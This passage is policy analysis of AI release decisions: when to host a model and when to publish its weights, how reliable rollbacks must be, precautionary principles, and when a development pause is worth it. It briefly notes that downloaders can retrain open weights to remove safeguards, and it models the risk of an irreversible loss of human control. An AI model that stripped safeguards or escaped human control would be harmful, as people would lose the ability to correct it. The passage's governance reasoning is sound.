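That holds only if the rollback works. Hosting is better than testing first as long as the average loss from an unsafe model stays below 23. If a failed rollback would let the loss reach 100, the rollback has to succeed at least 91% of the time. A developer that has never practised a rollback has no good grounds for claiming that rate. No rollback would achieve it for a harm that is complete within seconds, such as a leaked recipe for a pathogen.

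The last row also depends on hosting bringing the full benefit. Tse and colleagues list several benefits that may need open weights, such as studying a model's internal workings or using it where sensitive data can't leave the user's site. If hosting brings a benefit of 9 instead of 10, its expected value falls to 7.08, and testing first is again the better option.

A developer could also host the model for a year and then publish the weights if it has proved safe. If the year of hosting reduces the benefit by 0.5, this option is worth 7.54, more than the other two. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) offers similar reasoning to firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that pays for a limited pilot can still abandon the technology, just as it could if it waited, but it also learns how the technology works in its own business. The firm risks only its own money, whereas a developer's pilot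 exposes other people to the model, so the developer has to show that the harms from the pilot itself are limited.

A year of hosting a model without incident is also weaker evidence than it seems that releasing the weights would be safe. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which customers of the hosted version can't do. The developer has to attempt that retraining itself before it releases the weights.

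### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the economists' idea into advice for regulators. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. For an AI model, a regulator might keep the option open by requiring a year of hosting before publication, and people would lose whatever benefit earlier publication would have brought.

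In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein admits that the first principle is vague, and that in one sense every loss is irreversible because time runs only forwards. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The principle applies only to losses that are large as well as permanent. It implies that regulators should pay something for flexibility, but doesn't specify how much.

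Sunstein also separates two meanings of irreversibility: the economists' option value, and the loss of something that differs in kind from anything people could receive in exchange, such as a species. He says such goods are not infinitely valuable, and that this second meaning doesn't by itself recommend any particular policy. Many people would put a lasting loss of human control in this category and object to scoring it as −100. They can still use the table to see which choices leave the developer able to change course.

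Sunstein contrasts two attitudes to uncertainty, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn." He worries about waiting in the case of climate change, since the damage may become permanent before better evidence arrives. Developers who haven't published a model's weights can take precautions and wait for evidence at the same time, because keeping the weights private does both. Once a system is in use, however, waiting can let the harm grow, as when staff at the benefits office lose more of their skills each year it waits for proof of the loss.

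A pause in AI development can have the same problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk of an irreversible loss of human control in two parts. One grows with the time people spend running models of a given ability, and the other grows with each advance to a more capable model. A pause removes the second part while it lasts, but existing models keep running. If they carry a risk of 1% a month, the risk over a year's pause is about 11%, and the pause is worthwhile only if researchers use the year to reduce the risk from later models by more than that.

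In Gan's main scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times safer to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, which takes at least 17 months with all of the developer's computing power. A developer that did enough safety research first and then repeated its original development path could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if the research were much less productive than the scenario assumes. Its customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. The scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If developers learned nothing from the research, they would be delayed without being any safer.

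### When the precaution is irreversible

Delaying a useful treatment can also do irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for it. Suppose a medical model has the same 92% chance of being safe as before and would save 1,000 lives a year if it is. Suppose also that a year of testing would expose an unsafe model half the time. Waiting that year would cause 920 deaths on average. Testing would save more lives than that only if an unsafe release would kill more than 23,000 people. That is easy to imagine for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, but not for one that reads X-rays, which the developer should probably release under supervision while watching the results.

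The OECD says that an analysis of climate policy has to include both irreversible climate damage and irreversible spending on emission controls. An honest case for delaying an AI model should likewise include the irreversible losses the delay would cause. These are often harder to list, because patients who die during the delay don't know that an earlier release would have saved them.

A country or company can also permanently lose its lead by stopping. Gan's model therefore limits the delay, based on an estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause, the pause may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. This risk is a stronger reason to seek agreements with rivals, or to keep pauses shorter than the lead, than it is to never pause.

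Governments may not give back powers they took as a precaution. A licensing system for AI could last as long as Michigan's emergency law of 1945, whether or not the danger proved real. An expiry date in the law would preserve the option of ending it. Developers cannot recall model weights that people have already copied, so if wrongly restricting a model and wrongly releasing it look equally bad, a temporary restriction is easier to correct.

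### Designing systems that people can recall

Whether a developer can recall a system depends mostly on decisions made before anyone uses it. If the developer hosts the model, keeps the previous version ready and reserves the right to restrict access in its contracts, it can limit use of the model or return to the earlier version when something goes wrong. Doing this work in advance lets the developer respond even to faults nobody predicted.

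Designers can do something similar for dependence. The hospital network could run one ward without the AI system for a day each month. The staff would stay in practice, and managers would learn how much disruption a shutdown causes while the hospital could still tolerate it. If the disruption grew every month, they would have a warning long before the switch became useless.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the precautions have to be built into the model, because a filter on a hosted service doesn't apply when people run the model themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites recent evidence suggesting that removing harmful topics from the training data prevents misuse more robustly, though methods for making open-weight models safe are still immature. Tse and colleagues would set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones,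 since nobody can rely on later controls to limit the damage from a mistake.

Recall also has a drawback, because a model that its developer can take back from criminals can also be taken back from everyone else. The June export controls cut off Anthropic's customers, but a hospital running an open-weight model on its own hardware would have been unaffected, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to study the attack on it. A rule that every model must stay recallable would remove the protection that open-weight models give such users.

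*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of a release. A developer could publish a model whose worst plausible misuse is tolerable, and keep hosting one that might help somebody make a pathogen. It can open a closed model later if the evidence improves, but it can't take back a model it has published, so it should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it.
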